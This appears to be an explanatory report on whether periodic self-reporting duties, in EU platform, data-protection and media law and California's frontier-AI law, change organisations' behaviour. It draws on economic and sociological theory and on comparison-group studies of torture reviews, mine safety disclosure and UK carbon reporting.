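# Do periodic self-reporting duties change behaviour in technology regulation?

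## What periodic self-reporting duties are, and how change is judged

A periodic self-reporting duty requires a party to report on its own conduct at fixed intervals, to a regulator or the public. Such duties are common in technology regulation. Since 1991, governments in the European Union have had to report every two years on how much European work their television channels show. Every six months, the largest online platforms publish figures on the posts they remove. A 2025 law requires the biggest developers of advanced AI models to send the state of California regular summaries of certain risks.

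Periodic self-reporting duties appeal to legislators because the reporter already holds the facts and reading a report costs a regulator far less than carrying out an inspection. It is hard to establish whether the duty changes what the reporter does or only produces a report.

### Periodic reports and their neighbours

A periodic self-reporting duty requires an organisation to report about itself on a fixed schedule. Several other instruments share one of these two features and often appear in the same law, so it helps to distinguish them at the start.

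An event-triggered report is due only when something happens. The standard example is the breach notice under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. According to *Notification of data breaches*, from the Greek regulator HDPA, an organisation must report a breach that is likely to put people's rights at risk, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If an organisation reports nothing, it may have good security or it may have missed a breach, and the regulator cannot tell which. Under a periodic duty, failing to report is itself a violation.

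Other duties require organisations to keep records for inspection. Under Article 30 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), organisations must keep a written record of what personal data they process, for what purpose and who receives it, and show it to the authority on request. The Irish Data Protection Commission, in its *Records of Processing (Article 30) Guidance*, treats a well-drafted record as a way for a company to show that it has considered the purpose of its processing. But if the authority never asks for the record, it might never be read outside the company.

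Some reports come from outsiders. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires two kinds, according to the final text from the Council of the EU. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit every year. "Trusted flaggers", expert bodies whose notices of illegal content get priority, must publish yearly reports listing the notices they sent to each company and what the company did about them. Both could provide verification, meaning a check of a report by someone other than its author. A trusted flagger's count is useful because it can be compared with the platform's published count of the same notices.

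Real laws mix these instruments. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes a loosely periodic duty on large developers. They must provide a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The law also has duties triggered by events. It requires a "transparency report" with each new model and notice of a critical safety incident within 15 days of its discovery. In the Digital Services Act, "transparency report" instead means a platform's periodic totals on its content moderation. That act also requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for individual moderation decisions in a public database, which is closer to a running log than to a periodic report. Very large platforms must also complete a systemic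 risk assessment, which covers the risks their services create for society, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive is the EU's law on television and video-on-demand. In the version consolidated after its last major amendment (European Union, 2018), governments must report on how they apply the rules, but much of the conduct they report on is that of broadcasters. For each television channel that falls short of the target for European works, the government must give the reasons and the measures it has adopted or envisages. This is only indirectly self-reporting, because the government accounts for its own supervision with figures about broadcasters' schedules.

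### The regimes side by side

The table sets out the main reporting duties in each regime.

| Regime | Who reports | To whom | How often | Public? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive | National governments | European Commission | Every two years on European works; every three on accessibility and media literacy | Mainly through the Commission's own reports | The Commission, with an independent study for on-demand services |
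| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | National data protection authority | No general interval: breach notices after the event, records on request | Generally no | The authority, when it asks or investigates |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries | The public; very large platforms also send risk and audit reports to regulators | Yearly; every six months for very large platforms' moderation figures | Yes, with some redactions | Regulators; for very large platforms also a yearly independent audit |
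| Voluntary AI commitments | Developers that choose to | Mostly the public | No interval in law | Where the developer publishes | Nobody has a legal duty to |
| Frontier AI laws (California's SB 53) | Large frontier AI developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | No, for the periodic risk summaries | The state; the law demands no outside audit |

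The GDPR imposes few periodic reports on companies, although people often cite it as the model of a reporting regime. It relies on internal records and breach notices, so evidence about it bears on periodic reporting only by analogy. Its reporting rules may change. The Council of the EU announced in October 2026 that the member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection and cyber reporting (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The audiovisual rules are also due for revision, but this has been postponed to the first quarter of 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026), a French trade press item.

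The California legislature gave its own account, in the findings of SB 53, of how one of the two AI rows led to the other. It found that the major developers had made it industry practice to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It also found that not all developers report consistently or fully enough, and concluded that reporting has to be mandatory. Yet the periodic part of the mandate is confidential. The Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers to a secure portal for their risk summaries, and the statute exempts those summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot read them to see whether they change anything.

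### Four levels of change

A reporting duty can have an effect at four levels: the party files a report, its internal procedures change, the practice the rule targets changes, and the harm or benefit to other people changes.

An invented platform, Plaza, must report every six months how fast it removes illegal posts after someone notifies it. (The Digital Services Act requires a similar figure, the median time a company needs to act on a notice.) Before the duty began, Plaza took about 24 hours.

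Plaza files its first report on time, giving a median removal time of 24 hours. It has obeyed the reporting rule, but illegal posts stay up as long as before.

*Procedure.* To produce the figure, Plaza has to start logging when each notice arrives and when a moderator acts on it. It also appoints a manager to sign off the figure, and the manager starts to look at it every month.

*Practice.* The manager sees that notices pile up overnight and hires a night shift. Illegal posts now come down in 12 hours.

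*Outcome.* Fewer people see threats or fraudulent offers, and fewer are harmed by them. But moderators in a hurry may also take down lawful posts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive about moderation decisions and how often they reverse those decisions, which gives a partial view of this problem.

Change at one level does not guarantee change at the next. If Plaza builds the log and names the manager but still takes 24 hours to remove posts, it has changed only its procedures. This is box-ticking, or symbolic compliance, in which a company meets the form of the duty without changing the practice the duty is aimed at. A change in practice may also do little to improve the outcome. If most of the people who will ever see an illegal post see it within three hours, cutting the removal time from 24 hours to 12 spares very few of them.

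Even an accurate figure can misrepresent the practice it is meant to measure. Suppose Plaza receives 100 valid notices a week, 60 about counterfeit goods and 40 about violent threats, and handles each in 24 hours. It then decides to handle the counterfeits first because they are easy. Those now take 2 hours and the threats take 72. The median drops from 24 hours to 2, since more than half the notices are about counterfeits, but the average rises from 24 hours to 30. A reader who saw only the median would conclude that Plaza had improved greatly, even though threats, the most important notices, now take three times as long.

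Researchers studying reporting duties therefore have to specify which level they measured. The reports themselves provide abundant evidence on filing, but evidence on outcomes usually has to come from other sources.

### Why an improvement after the law proves little

A rise in the number of reports is the weakest evidence that behaviour has changed, because the law requires the reports and their number depends on how many parties it covers. The list of platform reports in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* runs from late 2023 to August 2026 and grew partly because new services came under the stricter duty. Temu's first report dates from November 2024 and that of WhatsApp Channels from August 2026. Stripchat lost its status as a very large platform in May 2025, and the Commission no longer expects these reports from it. These additions and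 removals are unrelated to how any platform moderates content.

An improvement in practice is more interesting, but it has the same weakness. If Plaza's median removal time falls from 24 hours to 12 in the year after the duty begins, and the faster removal is real and covers threats as well as counterfeits, reporting may have caused the change, but so may at least three other things.

Selection can distort comparisons between parties under a duty and those outside it, because the two groups may differ in ways that affect the result. Legislators rarely choose at random who must report. The Digital Services Act exempts micro and small enterprises from the yearly report unless they run a very large platform. The audiovisual directive exempts on-demand services with a low turnover or a small audience from its quota for European works. SB 53 applies its periodic duty only to developers with more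 than $500 million in annual revenue. If reporting platforms remove illegal posts faster than exempt ones, the reason may be that large companies can afford to employ moderators overnight. Voluntary schemes make this problem worse, because the companies that sign up may already have been doing most of what the commitment asks. Timing can also mislead, because legislators often act after an unusually bad year, and the following year tends to be more ordinary with or without a new law.

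A reporting duty is almost always introduced alongside other rules, which makes its own effect hard to isolate. The Digital Services Act also obliges platforms to provide an easy way to notify them of illegal content, to decide on notices in a timely manner, to give trusted flaggers priority and to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material. Any of these duties could speed up removal at Plaza even if it never filed a report. The effects are even harder to separate under the audiovisual directive. According to the European Commission report on the years 2015 to 2019, governments used to supply data on European works in on-demand services every four years. The 2018 amendment cut the interval to two years, and the same article now obliges those services to give European works at least 30% of their catalogues. If the share of European works then rises, the quota is at least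 as good an explanation as the more frequent reporting.

Better measurement is the third, and the easiest to overlook. A reporting duty changes how people count. Before the duty Plaza had no log, so its "24 hours" was a guess, and the fall to 12 may be partly a correction. Conversely, a company that starts to look properly for data breaches will find more of them and may appear to have become less safe. A change in the reporting form also affects the figures. The European Commission notes that platforms' early reports varied widely in format and content categories. Standard templates took effect in July 2025, and the first harmonised reports came out in February 2026. A jump in a platform's figures between an old report and a new one may therefore reflect a new definition rather than a change in moderation.

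### What a comparison group adds

In all these cases, nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the duty. A comparison group of similar parties that do not have the duty provides an estimate.

Suppose a platform much like Plaza operates outside the duty, and its median falls over the same year from 26 hours to 18, because both companies bought the same detection software. Plaza improved by 12 hours and its counterpart by 8. The estimate of the duty's effect is the difference between the two changes:

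(12 − 24) − (18 − 26) = −4 hours

So we attribute 4 of the 12 hours to the duty. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for the platforms' different starting levels and for anything that affected both equally, such as the software. It makes one large assumption, that without the duty Plaza's median would have changed by as much as the other platform's. If the two medians moved in parallel for several years before the duty began, the assumption is easier to believe, though still not proven. Two platforms are also far too few, since either may have had an unusual year. The cleanest design assigns the duty by lottery, so that the groups do not differ systematically at the outset.

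When several duties take effect at once, a comparison group isolates the effect of reporting only if it is subject to all the other duties but not the reporting duty. If Plaza's counterpart is not subject to any of the Digital Services Act, the 4 hours measure the effect of the whole Act.

The Act contains something close to such a case. A web host that stores customers' sites but does not itself spread them to the public must accept notices of illegal content and explain its removals, whatever its size. Once it outgrows the small-enterprise category, the only duty the Act's due diligence chapter adds is to publish a yearly report. Comparing hosts just above the threshold with hosts just below it would therefore nearly isolate the effect of reporting. But the hosts below it are exempt from reporting and so publish no removal times, which means a researcher would have to measure both groups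 independently.

Researchers cannot compare very large platforms in the EU with similar ones without the duty, because it applies to every platform with more than 45 million users there. They can compare a platform's conduct in Europe with its conduct elsewhere, but if the company uses one moderation system worldwide, any effect of the duty will appear in both places. The study will then find little or no effect, even if the duty changed a great deal.

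## Why reporting might change behaviour, and why it might not

Researchers who measure whether conduct changed after a reporting duty began still need to explain why it did or didn't. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have offered several explanations of how reporting could change conduct. Some researchers expect a duty to work only if somebody checks the reports, while others think it could work even if nobody outside the company reads them.

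### Fear of punishment

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic theory of deterrence. In that theory, a firm breaks a rule when its gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches it. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm that breaks a rule can either report the violation and pay f for certain, or conceal it and pay a larger amount, s, if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability q. The firm therefore reports only if f ≤ q × s, and it commits the violation only if its gain is at least the smaller of f and q × s.

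A hypothetical firm has a violation to hide and a report due. Fixing the violation costs 15, leaving it unfixed and reporting it truthfully costs 20, and filing a false report costs 100 if the regulator catches it.

When the chance of detection (q) is 0.1, lying costs the firm 10 on average, less than fixing the problem or admitting it, so the firm lies and fixes nothing. When q is 0.25, lying costs 25 on average and fixing the problem becomes the cheapest choice. Only the higher chance of detection changes the firm's choice, because the reporting form and the penalties are the same in both cases.

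If the regulator publishes the reports and a truthful admission brings public criticism worth another 10, telling the truth costs 30. At q = 0.1 publication changes nothing, because the firm was going to lie anyway and only firms that admit something are criticised. With better verification, publication does matter, but its effect depends on how expensive the problem is to fix.

| Chance of catching a lie | Public criticism | Cost of fixing | Cost of a truthful report | Expected cost of lying | Cheapest choice |
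|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 10 | Lie |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 10 | Lie |
| 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Fix |
| 0.25 | 0 | 22 | 20 | 25 | Admit, without fixing |
| 0.25 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 25 | Fix |
| 0.25 | 0 | 28 | 20 | 25 | Admit, without fixing |
| 0.25 | 10 | 28 | 30 | 25 | Lie |

Public criticism pushes the firm to solve its problem when fixing it costs 22, but when fixing it costs 28, the same criticism makes a firm that would have reported honestly lie instead. A regulator that publishes reports therefore has to check more of them to keep them honest. Honest reporting costs the firm no more than lying once the checking rate, q, reaches 0.2 without criticism or 0.3 with it. In two of the rows, the firm reports accurately but leaves the problem unsolved.

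Kaplow and Shavell proved that for any inspection scheme, a regulator can design one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour for less money, by setting the penalty for confession equal to the expected penalty for concealment. They did not argue that self-reporting makes firms behave better. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms have a violation and that the regulator inspects a tenth of the firms that have not confessed. Without reports, it makes 100 inspections. If the 400 confess, it needs only 60. Any improvement in conduct has to come from how the regulator uses the 40 inspections it has saved. The saving also shrinks as conduct improves. If 300 of the 400 fix their problems and file clean reports, 900 firms claim to be clean, and inspecting a tenth of them takes 90 inspections.

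Later theory does not settle how self-reporting affects conduct. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, modelled markets with few competitors and found that introducing self-reporting can raise or lower compliance. If audits cost the same for firms of all sizes, compliance falls in a sufficiently concentrated market and rises in a sufficiently competitive one. If larger firms cost more to audit, the pattern reverses. The regulator in their model maximises overall welfare, so it may accept more violations to reduce enforcement costs. They also quote a 2011 review by Toffel and Short, who called the connection between self-reporting and better compliance or less harm "unclear".

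This assumes that a firm knows its own conduct and the odds of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell listed reasons why real firms report falsely or not at all. The discount for confessing may be too small, or the firm may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty. It may also not know that it has broken the law, for example because it doesn't realise that the law covers a chemical it uses. Inspectors make mistakes too. If the regulator checks a quarter of the reports but recognises only half of the false ones, q is 0.125 and the expected penalty for lying is 12.5, so the firm whose fix costs 15 goes back to lying.

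Many technology duties carry no penalty for an honest admission, so f = 0 in the model. Plaza, the invented platform, may pay nothing for publishing its removal time of 24 hours. Reporting the truth then never costs more than lying, and it costs much less than running a night shift. Deterrence theory therefore predicts accurate reports and unchanged practice, unless someone other than an enforcer reacts to the number.

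### Pressure from readers

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international disclosure policies and described how disclosure could change an organisation's behaviour. The organisation discloses something about itself. People who use the information, such as customers, investors, workers or neighbours, take it in and change what they do. The organisation notices and changes its practice in response. The policy fails if any of these steps does not happen.

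Each step has to fit into decisions people already make. Users must find the information valuable for their own goals, get it when and where they make decisions, and understand it. The organisation must care about the users' response, be able to act on it and understand what caused it. A car maker with a design cycle of three or four years cannot respond quickly when sales of its less stable models drop. A chemical company may interpret bad publicity as a demand for less pollution in general when residents are worried only about carcinogens.

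Los Angeles's restaurant grades meet nearly all these requirements. Each restaurant posts a hygiene grade of A, B or C at its entrance, where customers are deciding whether to go in. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and hygiene improved. But health inspectors assign the grades, so the case is stronger evidence for disclosure than for self-reporting.

Employers' data sheets on hazardous chemicals had much less effect. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers could understand only about 60% of the contents, and a worker who understands the sheet may still find it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use another substance. The effect of reporting also depends heavily on the reader's power. American banks' mortgage figures, for example, ordinarily have little influence on lending, but executives become highly sensitive to them when their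 bank wants to merge with another, because they must then satisfy community lending requirements.

Organisations sometimes change their behaviour before anyone responds to their reports. Managers who care about market share or reputation may reduce pollution or introduce healthier products because they expect a public reaction. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a report had no effect.

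Readers can also react in ways that defeat the purpose. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to choose cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. For this reason, Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have "effects" from policies that are "effective". Of the eight policies they examined most closely, they rated three as highly effective, three as moderately effective and two as ineffective. The policies they rated higher were those whose information fitted better into people's decisions. However, they judged both the fit and the effectiveness themselves, so this pattern illustrates their theory but does not test it.

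Users are probably the weak point for technology reports, because someone deciding where to post a video is unlikely to look up a platform's median removal time first. Regulators, researchers and journalists are more plausible readers, though only regulators can order a change. On this theory, public reports should have more effect than confidential ones, but only if some reader has a real choice to make.

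### What a company learns about itself

Compiling a report may also change a company from the inside, regardless of who reads it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied rules that require firms to plan. American meat processors, for instance, must identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each and decide how to monitor it. Coglianese and Lazer consider a disclosure rule an elementary form of this approach if it is meant to make managers more aware of their firm's effects on others, because planning starts with gathering information.

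Their argument depends on the cost of looking for problems. In one of their examples, a planning exercise has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million, so it is worth $100,000 on average. If the exercise costs $150,000, the firm will not do it voluntarily. If the law requires the exercise, the regulator has to enforce only the planning, because a firm that finds the saving will adopt the change without further pressure. The change may also benefit the public.

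The calculation changes if planning might uncover something that is good for the public but bad for the firm's profits. Coglianese and Lazer add a 10% chance that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on a remedy that the planning uncovers. The planning is now worth minus $100,000 to the firm on average, before counting what the planning itself costs, so the firm would rather not know. If it has to look, it has a reason to obscure what it finds or to treat the planning as a "paper exercise". Coglianese and Lazer think that the regulator must usually enforce both the planning and the action that follows. In food safety, for example, inspectors find it hard to trace contaminated meat to a particular plant, so the plant suffers little from its own carelessness.

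A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how they could reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but not to carry out those plans. In a survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of facilities reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. This figure is self-reported, the survey had no comparison group, and "some" may mean one small project. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies like this one can yield positive results, but that the results are not significant or reliable enough for these strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

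If companies change mainly because they learn from reporting, a confidential report should work about as well as a public one, and most of the change should come in the first few rounds. Plaza's manager, for example, can discover the overnight backlog only once. Whether Plaza then adds a night shift depends on what it would lose by leaving the backlog alone.

### Reports as ceremony

Sociologists have a less hopeful explanation of the same paperwork. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not the structures help with the work. No-smoking signs protect a firm against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them, and an economic analysis can reassure investors even if no one reads or believes it. Organisations then let these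 structures diverge from what their staff actually do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to establish whether a school has educated its pupils. Outsiders can judge a platform's removal time more easily than its systemic risk assessment, so decoupling should be more common in risk assessments than in removal figures.

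Lauren Edelman applied these ideas to law. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman studied the personnel practices of 52 organisations using event-history analysis, which examines when each organisation adopts a practice. The civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and formal protections spread. This changed procedures, but it does not establish that employers treated people more fairly. A later article by Edelman, from 1992, explains how procedures can change without treatment becoming fairer. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Organizations and Law*, Edelman pointed out that the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, which left employers to work out what the term meant and measure their own compliance.

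In *Working Law* (University of Chicago Press, 2016), Edelman extended the argument to the courts. Judges often accepted an employer's policies as evidence that it obeyed the law, even when the policies had done little to change how it hired or promoted people. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has since made a similar argument about corporate privacy programmes.

Clearer rules would narrow this gap but make planning duties less flexible. Coglianese and Lazer point out that inspectors can hardly enforce a vague planning duty without being arbitrary, but that a very detailed one removes the flexibility that made planning attractive.

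Audits do not necessarily solve the problem. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work those systems are supposed to control, so the audit becomes a ritual of reassurance. For example, an auditor could confirm that Plaza keeps a log and that a manager signs it without learning how long a violent threat stays online.

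Box-ticking leaves practice unchanged. A reported measure can also make practice worse once people start to aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Fung and colleagues collected several examples. Teachers may teach to the test, and surgeons whose results are public may avoid the most difficult patients. Some companies have achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing their definitions or estimating techniques. Readers can add to the distortion. Journalists, for example, treated the weight of toxic releases as a ranking of danger to health, which encouraged companies to cut weight when toxicity and exposure mattered more. Plaza similarly put counterfeits before threats. Fung and colleagues recommend updating the measures periodically to limit such problems.

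### The defenders' reply

Defenders of reporting duties can accept much of this and still argue that even ritual reporting leaves a company with staff, data and signed statements that somebody may use later. Fung and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that when legislation forced chief executives to sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some said they had focused on the total for the first time. Managers responsible for safety or the environment may also use disclosure rules to argue for changes they already wanted.

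Written reports can also strengthen deterrence. A false report stays on file, and a regulator that obtains a new source of data years later can check the old report against it. For a careful firm, the relevant chance of detection is therefore higher than the share of reports the regulator checks in the year they arrive.

Edelman's work on the courts suggests the opposite, and the disagreement is about what officials do with the material. A regulator can search Plaza's log and find that threats stayed online for 72 hours. But a judge can accept the log's existence as proof of diligence, which leaves Plaza better protected than if it had kept no log.

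### When a duty should change practice

Together, the theories suggest that a periodic reporting duty is most likely to change a company's behaviour under five conditions: a measurable target, verification, a reader who can act on the reports, consequences for false or empty reports, and repetition. A company whose only obstacle was a lack of information about itself may need fewer of them.

A report first needs a measurable target, because inspectors and customers can do little with a general assurance. But companies can game a target, so verifiers should check the conduct itself, preferably using data that the company did not select. Verifiers need expertise as well as access. The US Department of Agriculture has inspectors in every meat plant it oversees, but a 2002 government report cited by Coglianese and Lazer found that they typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the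 plants' safety plans. Finally, at least one reader must be able to act on the report, whether that is a customer who can switch to a competitor or an authority whose approval the company wants.

Penalties for false reports are not enough, because the firm in the worked example has a fourth option. It can admit nothing and write only that it takes the rule seriously and regularly reviews its procedures, which no inspector could prove false. An empty report like this costs almost nothing whatever the value of q, so it remains cheaper than fixing the problem for 15 even with more inspections. The regulator has to reject such reports and make filing one cost more than 15.

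Repeated reporting helps when a repair lasts. At q = 0.1, one false report costs the firm 10 on average, less than the 15 it would pay for the repair. Two false reports cost 20 on average, while a lasting repair still costs 15. If the remedy is a night shift that costs 15 in every reporting period, repetition multiplies both costs by the same factor and the firm keeps lying.

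## Studies with comparison groups: torture, mines, carbon and pollution audits

The best tests of these theories come from outside technology. Researchers have compared governments that went through reviews of their torture record with those that did not, mines whose owners must publish safety records with those whose owners need not, and factories under two systems of pollution audit. None of these studies isolates the effect of a duty to report, because reporting always came with something else, such as questioning by experts or an audience of investors.

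### Repeated review under the torture convention

A state that ratifies the UN Convention Against Torture must report to the Committee Against Torture, a panel of independent experts, within a year and then at least every four years. The committee questions government representatives about the report in person and publishes recommendations. Many governments report late, and 25 of the 162 member states had not filed their first report by the end of 2017.

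Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, followed 154 member states of the Convention Against Torture from 1988 to 2014 to see whether reviews improved their conduct. All 154 had to report, so the study compares states that went through reviews with states that did not. It cannot show what would have happened if the convention had never required reports.

The outcome is the Protection Score, a measure of human rights developed by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. It covers killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention by the state as well as torture, so it can rise even if torture does not decline. It also adjusts for changes over time in how strictly monitors judge governments. Zero is the average across all countries and years, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

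States that attend reviews may differ from those that stay away, for example by having more capable civil servants, which could also affect how their police behave. To account for this, Creamer and Simmons estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, population, political system, past rights record, past reviews and several other characteristics. They gave more weight to the unexpected cases.

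An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that ten rich states score 1 and ten poor states score 0, whatever the committee does. Eight of the rich states and two of the poor ones go through a review. The reviewed states average 0.8 and the others 0.2, so review seems to raise the score by 0.6. The correction weights each reviewed state by 1 divided by its chance of review. That chance was 80% for rich states and 20% for poor ones, so the weights are 1.25 and 5. The reviewed group now counts as ten rich and ten poor states, with an average of 0.5. The same calculation also gives the unreviewed group an average of 0.5, so review no longer seems to raise the score.

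An ordinary regression can also correct for such differences, but it works poorly for characteristics that reviews change. For example, a review might lead a government to set up a national human rights institution, which then makes both the next review and better treatment of prisoners more likely. Weighting avoids having to choose between holding the institution constant, which would hide part of the first review's effect, and ignoring it, which would exaggerate the effect of the next one.

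Two years after a single review, a state scored 0.150 higher than a comparable state without one. This effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and in some versions of the model it is not distinguishable at all. Each additional review in a state's history was associated with a score about 0.235 higher, and the statistical evidence for this was much stronger. That does not prove the second effect is larger than the first, since the two estimates are not far apart. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the military and police leadership, and Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

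Weighting can correct only for measured characteristics. A government may both attend its reviews and improve its prisons because it sincerely wants to stop torture, a motive that no dataset records. Creamer and Simmons therefore tested how large such a hidden advantage would have to be to undermine their result. The effect of an additional review stayed significant at the 5% level if reviewed states had a hidden advantage of up to 0.1 points, and at the looser 10% level if it was 0.16 points. These margins are small, since Ukraine's score changed by more than that in a single year. However, states with good records were no more likely to report than others, and the states that never reported started with better scores and were later overtaken.

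### Why the text of the report may matter less

Governments seldom write frankly about torture, and autocracies often whitewash their reports. Creamer and Simmons argue that the process can work anyway, because a review prompts other people to produce information. Civil society organisations send the committee "shadow reports", which supplement or contradict the government's account, and committee members use them to question the government's representatives. Between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five alternative accounts for each government report, and in most years local organisations submitted more of them than international ones did. In Ecuador, for instance, a foundation for victims of violence gave an account of ill-treatment in detention that was inconsistent with the government's report, and the committee raised the discrepancy in its conclusions.

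Local groups wrote more shadow reports when a government tortured more, but the quality of the government's own report made practically no difference. However, local groups are much more reluctant to submit anything where torture is systematic, which limits shadow reports as a form of verification.

The reviews also drew attention from newspapers and parliaments. In fifteen Latin American countries, press coverage of the review process peaked in the year a country was reviewed. Venezuelan newspapers had almost ignored the committee until it reviewed Venezuela in 2014, when they published 25 articles about the review. Legislators often took longer to respond. In 2004 the committee recommended that Argentina create a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. Congress acted only in 2012, after a UN subcommittee had visited and one senator had urged colleagues to hurry because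 it would return. In Chile, a bill to align the definition of torture with the convention followed the committee's 2009 recommendations but never left the lower house. A second bill became law in 2016, after senators had removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture. Creamer and Simmons do not claim that the committee caused these laws, and they chose the region because it has active civil societies and a fairly free press.

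These histories suggest why one review achieves little. The committee's recommendations become more detailed with each round, and a government that ignored the last set faces public questions about it. A companion article, *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), documents four routes from reporting to better rights: changes in the attitudes of elites, learning within government, mobilisation at home and the development of law. Most of these take years, and none requires the original report to be honest. A government could not expect the same effect from posting a report on a website every four years if nobody questioned it about the contents.

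### Investors and rivals as readers

A section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US finance law, provides a cleaner test of publicity because it changed only where information appeared. Since 2000, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects US mines, has published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website. Congress added the section after a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly because they sell shares to the public, to disclose safety information that was already online. They must include their serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual financial reports. They also have an event-triggered duty to file a notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order.

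Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared 2,726 mines whose owners had the new reporting duty with 23,533 whose owners did not, using data from 2002 to 2013. They used a difference-in-differences design and found that citations per inspection hour fell by 11%, and injuries by 13%, relative to the mines without the duty. They counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, which are hard to conceal. The fall in injuries is equivalent to about one fewer such injury each year for every 500 full-time miners.

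Output per hour in the affected coal mines fell by 7.1% relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues assumed that labour costs equal about 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so the extra hours cost about 0.9% of revenue. This cost makes the safety finding more credible, because a company that had only changed its paperwork would have no reason to dig more slowly.

Citations for minor violations, which owners do not have to publish, also fell, and so did injuries. This is evidence against the possibility that inspectors became more lenient once a citation could embarrass a listed company. Public anger after the disaster could also have caused the declines if it put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 safety law that followed a similar disaster and applied to every mine. Listed and private owners reacted alike to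 that law, and their safety records had moved in parallel for years before 2010. Some doubt remains because the Dodd-Frank Act imposed other duties on listed companies at the same time, including one on minerals from Congo.

Repeating public information in financial reports could prevent injuries because the reports brought together the figures for each company. Before 2010, anyone who wanted a company's safety record had to work out which subsidiaries owned which mines and then add up the figures. After 2010, share prices fell by an average of 0.7% in the five trading days after an imminent danger order. They had hardly moved when such orders appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that invest according to social criteria.

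The evidence on share prices is fairly weak, and 114 of the 151 companies never had to file a danger notice, so investors may not be the whole explanation. Top managers must certify their company's financial reports, so the new rule also put safety records in front of them every quarter. That fits the theory that companies learn from compiling reports, but the study cannot separate the effect of learning from fear of investors.

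Since 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on a stock exchange have had to include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many had already published their emissions voluntarily. In *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, Grewal compared those that had already published voluntarily with companies outside the UK that also did so but had no such duty. After the rule took effect, the UK companies' emissions fell by 11.8% relative to the others, and emissions per unit of revenue fell by 11.7%. A comparison with private UK companies, which the rule did not cover, led to similar conclusions.

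Grewal attributes much of this to what the volunteers learned about other companies. A company might have looked good among the minority that published, then found that it ranked poorly once its rivals had to publish too. Companies whose ranking worsened made larger cuts, especially if they thought their emissions threatened their reputation. Companies in high-emission industries also cut more, which Grewal interprets as preparation for carbon taxes or other costly regulation. If so, part of the effect came from the threat of stricter rules rather than from the reports.

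The mine study relies largely on inspectors' records, but in the carbon study the companies supplied the emissions data. UK law makes a false statement in the directors' report a crime, and Grewal checked whether changes in how companies calculated their emissions could explain the fall. The rule covers only a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, so a company could still lower its figures without helping the climate, for example by buying parts it used to make. British companies also faced several other carbon policies in these years. Grewal excluded companies that these policies might have affected, which helps only if the search for them was complete.

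The UK result also complicates the use of comparison groups. If companies respond to their rivals' reports, a reporting duty can change the behaviour of companies it does not cover. A study that uses those companies for comparison will underestimate the duty's effect.

### Companies that confess

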